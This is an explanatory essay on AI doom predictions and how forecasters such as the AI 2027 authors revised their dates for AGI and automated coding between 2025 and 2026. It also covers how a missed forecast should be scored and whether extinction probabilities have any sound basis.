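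A bet Yudkowsky made in 2017 is more exact. The economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Ignoring interest, he gains $100 if the world ends and loses $100 if it doesn't, so he comes out ahead on average only if the chance of doom by then is above 50%. A loss would count against anyone who thought doom by 2030 more likely than not. It wouldn't settle whether AI would kill everyone later, and he has not promised to change his mind about that.

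Yudkowsky's main claim in *Time* magazine in 2023 has a condition instead of a date. He wrote that if someone builds a superhumanly smart AI, the most likely result is that everyone dies. Miller's prediction was due in 1843 whatever anyone did, but Yudkowsky's is due only when such an AI exists. It would fail if people built one and lived alongside it for years. This only partly answers the question about a stopping point, because computers have been superhuman at chess for decades, and unless Yudkowsky says how capable an AI must be, he can always reply that the dangerous kind has not yet arrived.

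Other critics accuse the whole AI-safety movement of crying wolf. Around the start of 2025, a writer who supports the movement checked the accusations of five critics and found that none cited a specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had since failed. The writer then asked for examples on Twitter and received none that qualified. This was a weak test, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them shared the writer's views. The criteria were also strict and excluded calls for regulation.

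The critics have a better case against calls for strict rules. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, classed models trained with as few as 10^23 computing operations as potential threats to humanity's existence if they went seriously wrong. Meta had already released a model above that threshold. Proposing strict rules is different from predicting disaster, but setting a threshold below harmless models already in use makes the next warning harder to believe.

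The writer also examined the common claim that people feared trains and electricity would end the world. Victorian doctors did worry that the motion of trains drove passengers insane, and New Yorkers protested about overhead wires in 1889 after a lineman was electrocuted in public view, but neither group seems to have expected the world to end. When a 2008 lawsuit claimed that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, physicists almost unanimously said it was safe. AI researchers have not given similar reassurance about AI, and many of them share the fear.

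### A date for reconsidering

Valentine (2025), who joined the community around LessWrong in 2011, proposed in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that its members "pause and seriously reconsider the focus on doom" if 2028 arrives and the situation feels much as it did in mid-2025. He thought the danger was real, but it bothered him that the alarm always seemed to be rising without arriving anywhere, like a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to climb in pitch forever. He wrote that the community had spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action, and that nobody can stay that frightened for decades without burning out.

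Valentine also suggested that some members were projecting very early trauma onto AI. He offered no evidence and admitted it would be hard to disprove. Even if he is right about their feelings, their warnings about AI could still be correct.

The first reply objected to checking the forecasts in 2028. Most people the commenter knew who expected advanced AI fairly soon thought it was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037. The commenter roughly estimated that a 2028 check would make no sense for about 80% of registered forecasts. Even the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress, gave more probability to 2029 than to 2027. These forecasts were also about when AI would gain certain abilities, and a catastrophe could come later.

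Valentine answered that he had not known this, because almost everything he heard was about the next few years. The commenter agreed that the shortest forecasts got the most attention, and expected many people to think the community had been confident in them. Miller had a similar problem with preachers, who scolded him for qualifying his prediction with an "if". An audience may remember a date as a promise even when the forecaster gave it as one possibility among many.

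Another participant thought 2032 or 2034 would be a better time to take stock. Companies have improved AI partly by using more and more computing power, and they may be unable to keep increasing it so fast after about 2030. Valentine worried that delaying the check for a decade could be part of the pattern he was describing. He has a point, but the review date has to depend on what people forecast. If 2028 passes uneventfully, that should count heavily against a forecast of doom in 2027 but only slightly against a forecast of advanced AI in 2035. The supporter who had searched for failed predictions took this approach, writing that it would be fair to say the movement had cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity did not appear within ten years.

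Valentine also foresaw that if AI 2027 turns out wrong, people could excuse it by saying that its popularity changed what happened. Warnings do sometimes prevent disasters. Programmers spent years repairing software that stored dates with two-digit years, and when computers kept working on 1 January 2000, many people decided that the fear had been silly. Dorothy Martin also said that her followers had prevented a flood, by spreading light, but the programmers could point to the faulty code they had fixed. Anyone who says that warnings averted an AI disaster should be able to show what people did differently and how it removed the danger.

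People have to decide how to live before they know whether a prediction will come true. The Atlantic's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) reports that Nate Soares, who runs the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, does not save for retirement. Some of the first Christians stopped working because they expected Christ's return, and the letters to the Thessalonians told them to go back to work.

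The same advice makes sense for someone who gives AI doom even a 50% chance within twenty years. Saving means giving up some spending money if doom comes, but a person without savings may face decades of poverty if it doesn't. The advice still allows bold choices such as leaving a good job to work on AI safety, because a young programmer can usually find another job later. Someone who has spent everything will find it much harder to recover and, like Charles Laughead, will have a strong motive not to notice that the date was wrong.

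## AI 2027, a forecast that moved later and then earlier

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story about a fictional company that automates its own research during 2027 and ends up with a superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. Scott Alexander, the blogger who defended early warnings with the example of the experimental drug, rewrote the text to make it more readable. In one of the story's two endings, the companies keep racing and the AI destroys humanity. The other is more hopeful. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

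Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that has revised its dates several times since. The revisions are easy to misread because they refer to different milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.
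- **AGI (artificial general intelligence):** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.
- **Superintelligence:** AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all of them.

The scenario's two endings start from roughly the same timeline, and only one of them ends in AI doom.

### One year in the title, many in the forecast

AI 2027 called its scenario "one of many possible futures". It used 2027 because that was the forecasters' modal year, the single year they thought most likely. Their median dates for AGI, by which they thought it had a 50% chance of having arrived, were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. A median usually falls after the modal year in forecasts like these, because AGI could arrive decades later than expected but only a few years earlier.

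The scenario's details were even less likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs develop in the scenario. He said that any exact guess about an AI's goals would be improbable.

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 15% in 2029, 10% in 2030, and 40% later or never. The most likely year, or mode, is 2027, although the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the milestone won't arrive that year. The median is the end of 2029, because the chances for 2027 through 2029 add up to 50%.

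If 2027 passes quietly, the forecaster drops the 20% and divides each of the other figures by 0.8 so they add up to 100% again. That gives 18.75% for 2028, 18.75% for 2029 and 12.5% for 2030, which together make 50%. The median date is now the end of 2030, a year later than before, although the forecaster has learned nothing else.

The forecaster could have calculated this change in advance. The chance of "later or never" rises from 40% to 50% if the milestone doesn't arrive in 2027 and falls to zero if it does. The average of those two results, weighted by their probabilities, is the original 40% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 0%).

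This explains a slow drift, but not the change in the AI 2027 forecast. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030. He had given AGI little chance of arriving in those nine months, so the median moved because he had changed his mind.

### Later dates in 2025

During 2025, many people who followed AI came to expect slower progress. A new kind of model, which reasons at length before answering, had improved quickly. But 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains that more than two-thirds of the improvement had come from giving the models more time to think, which companies could not repeat without many more chips. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) projected that AI would need about four more years to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability if the length of task it could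 complete doubled every 170 days. In August, Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI to the end of 2029.

The model behind the original dates also had faults. In mid-2025 a computational physicist went through its code and objected most strongly to one of its two main curves, which projected the length of task that AI could complete. The curve started at 15 minutes and assumed that each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the first took 4.5 months, the second about 4.1, and the third about 3.6. Even an infinite number of these doublings would take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity in under four years wherever it starts. Changing the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds moved the median date for superhuman coding to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

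The criticism was serious because the forecasters gave the curve about 40% of the weight in that version of the model and had no strong evidence for the 10%. Lifland accepted some of the physicist's points and revised the model. By July he had moved his own median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

At the end of the year the forecasters replaced the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old version had. They acknowledged that most of the change came from better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and that new evidence mattered less. This supports the physicist's complaint, because if modelling choices can move a date by several years, the original date was less firmly based on measurement than its graphs suggested.

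The new forecast also covered a very wide range of dates. Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by the middle of 2027, a 50% chance by the middle of 2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. Kokotajlo wrote that he felt coding was less than five years from full automation, but was mostly trusting the model over his feelings.

### Reports of a postponed doomsday

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress was "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and that he now said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". By January the press was writing about the end of the world. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "Leading AI Doomsayer". The Irish Examiner article went on to explain that he had pushed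 back the date when AI could code on its own.

The forecasters complained that several articles had compared their old modal year with a new median or with the new model's output, which made the change look bigger than it was. They said they had contacted every publication and that the only one to reply denied making a mistake. Their complaint was fair, but they had made the mistake easy to make by putting a single year in the title and waiting more than seven months to add a note at the top of the page saying that 2027 was only the modal year.

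Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, argued in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the United States had built its AI policy on a fantasy, and that stories like AI 2027 helped companies raise money by making AGI seem imminent. He wrote that even Kokotajlo now agreed that AGI probably wouldn't come this decade. That was true only by a small margin, since Kokotajlo's median of around 2030 means roughly even odds.

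When the scenario came out, Marcus had predicted that the future would almost certainly not match it, and its authors would have agreed. But he also wrote that AGI "is NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term, and never was". That forecast is much more confident than theirs, and people will be able to check it in January 2029.

### Earlier dates in 2026

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the first months of the scenario with what had happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on what they could measure was about 65% as fast as predicted, and they raised this to about 75% in July after more data came in. OpenAI's annual revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. On a test of fixing real software bugs, they had expected a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%.

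The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the result depended on how they combined them. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%. Progress was also well behind the forecast on how much AI speeds up AI research, which matters most because the rest of the scenario depends on it. The forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began.

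By April the dates were getting earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI coding had improved faster than the forecasters expected. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, had published better measurements, and new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo had also estimated that AI would need to complete tasks that take humans three years before it could replace human coders. He lowered this to one year because a new model from the AI company Anthropic had impressed him. Unlike the first two reasons, which are measurements, this is a judgement that another forecaster might not share.

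*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added another way of estimating the date, based on how much AI speeds up engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had made them twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that a company could do without human engineers once AI made them twenty times as fast. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 (twice as fast) to 19 (twenty times as fast), which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, giving May 2028. His overall forecast also allowed for the trend to speed up, and its median was November 2027.

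The starting figure was very uncertain. A METR study had found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, although METR thought this was too low. Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at about four times. The forecasters also disagreed about when the same milestone would arrive, with Brendan Halstead's median at January 2029 and Lifland's at January 2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also conceded that the scenario had wrongly predicted that the Chinese government would bring the country's AI projects together in mid-2026.

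In August the forecasters also began to make their dates conditional on AI developing as fast as technically possible. Earlier forecasts had been unclear about this, so the dates may differ partly because the question changed.

Then, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. The forecasters calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario.

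Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November below 4%. The forecasters tried to work out why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | around 2030 | 2035 |
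| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder, if nothing slows AI down | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, if there is no deliberate slowdown | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland's change was the most striking. In August he thought AI would not have an even chance of replacing a company's programmers until 2030. Three months later he expected it to replace the researchers as well, which is harder, by the end of 2027. Most of this change rested on one estimate of the speed-up at one company, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

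Others who took the METR report seriously changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought much of the change came from people catching up with evidence they should have accepted months before.

The forecasters gave their November post the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". If 2027 passes quietly, critics will quote that subtitle, just as they quoted the first title. The forecast's condition could also cause an argument, because the forecasters want companies to pause, and if companies do slow down, people will have to decide whether they slowed enough to excuse a missed forecast.

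### How much a miss should count

One way to judge how much a miss should lower a forecaster's credibility is to compare the probabilities that the forecaster and a sceptic gave to what happened. Suppose the forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and the sceptic gives it 1%. If it doesn't arrive, the forecaster will have given that outcome 80% and the sceptic 99%. The miss favours the sceptic by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24 to 1, so someone who had trusted them equally should now give the sceptic's view a weight of about 55%.

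If the first person had said 99%, the same miss would favour the sceptic by 0.99/0.01, or 99 to 1. Samuel Snow took that kind of risk when he wrote that Christ "will certainly come" on the day he had calculated. Five independent misses at 20% would together favour the sceptic by 1.24 to the fifth power, or about 2.9 to 1. But forecasts that share a mistaken assumption tend to fail together, so five of them may count for little more than one.

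The sceptic is taking a risk too. If the milestone arrives in 2027, the result will favour the person who said 20% over the sceptic by 20 to 1, which would outweigh all five of those misses. The AI Futures Project's own model did badly by this standard in November 2026. If METR's estimate is right, a rival model that gave the acceleration a 40% chance would have beaten it by more than 10 to 1.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checked forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that most had been too late, whereas critics of AI timelines usually look for forecasts that were too early. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting political events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024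 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, formerly the head of Google, was among the few who had predicted this, and Marcus had called his prediction "pure fantasy".

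Todd judged AI 2027 to be among the most accurate forecasts, since progress had run at 70–90% of its pace and most other forecasts had missed by more. He took that figure from the forecasters' own grading. He also isn't neutral, because he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. But the revenue and test scores are easy to check. Of his own five formal forecasts, three fell within the ranges he had given and two were much too slow. His results do not show that the later parts of the scenario will come true. He noted that AI had not yet had large effects on employment or the wider economy, as most forecasters had expected.

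### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Some critics think scoring is beside the point because nobody has good grounds for the numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a forecaster can justify a probability from similar past events, a reliable theory or a record of good predictions, and that forecasts of human extinction by AI have none of these. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but there is no similar count for AI.

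In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Few people changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has suggested 10–20%. But Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess".

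A good forecasting record would also do little to show that someone estimates rare dangers accurately, because a person could consistently exaggerate them and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%, even when the real chance is one in a million. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which of them was better.

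Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that such probabilities can still be useful, including for policy. A good argument for this view is that governments have to decide what to do about AI whether or not anyone has a reliable number, and they at least learn more about what an adviser believes from "3%" than from "a serious risk". But stating a belief exactly doesn't make it better founded, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a number can give a guess more authority than it deserves.

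Their argument is much weaker against AI timelines. Forecasters can measure how quickly AI is improving, and people can check a date within a few years, as Todd did. The AI Futures Project still had to guess how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace programmers, and in the first model one forecaster said six weeks and Lifland said ten years. But by January 2028 anyone will be able to see whether AI companies still need human researchers. Either result will provide very little evidence about whether the 3% or the 0.38% was closer to the truth.
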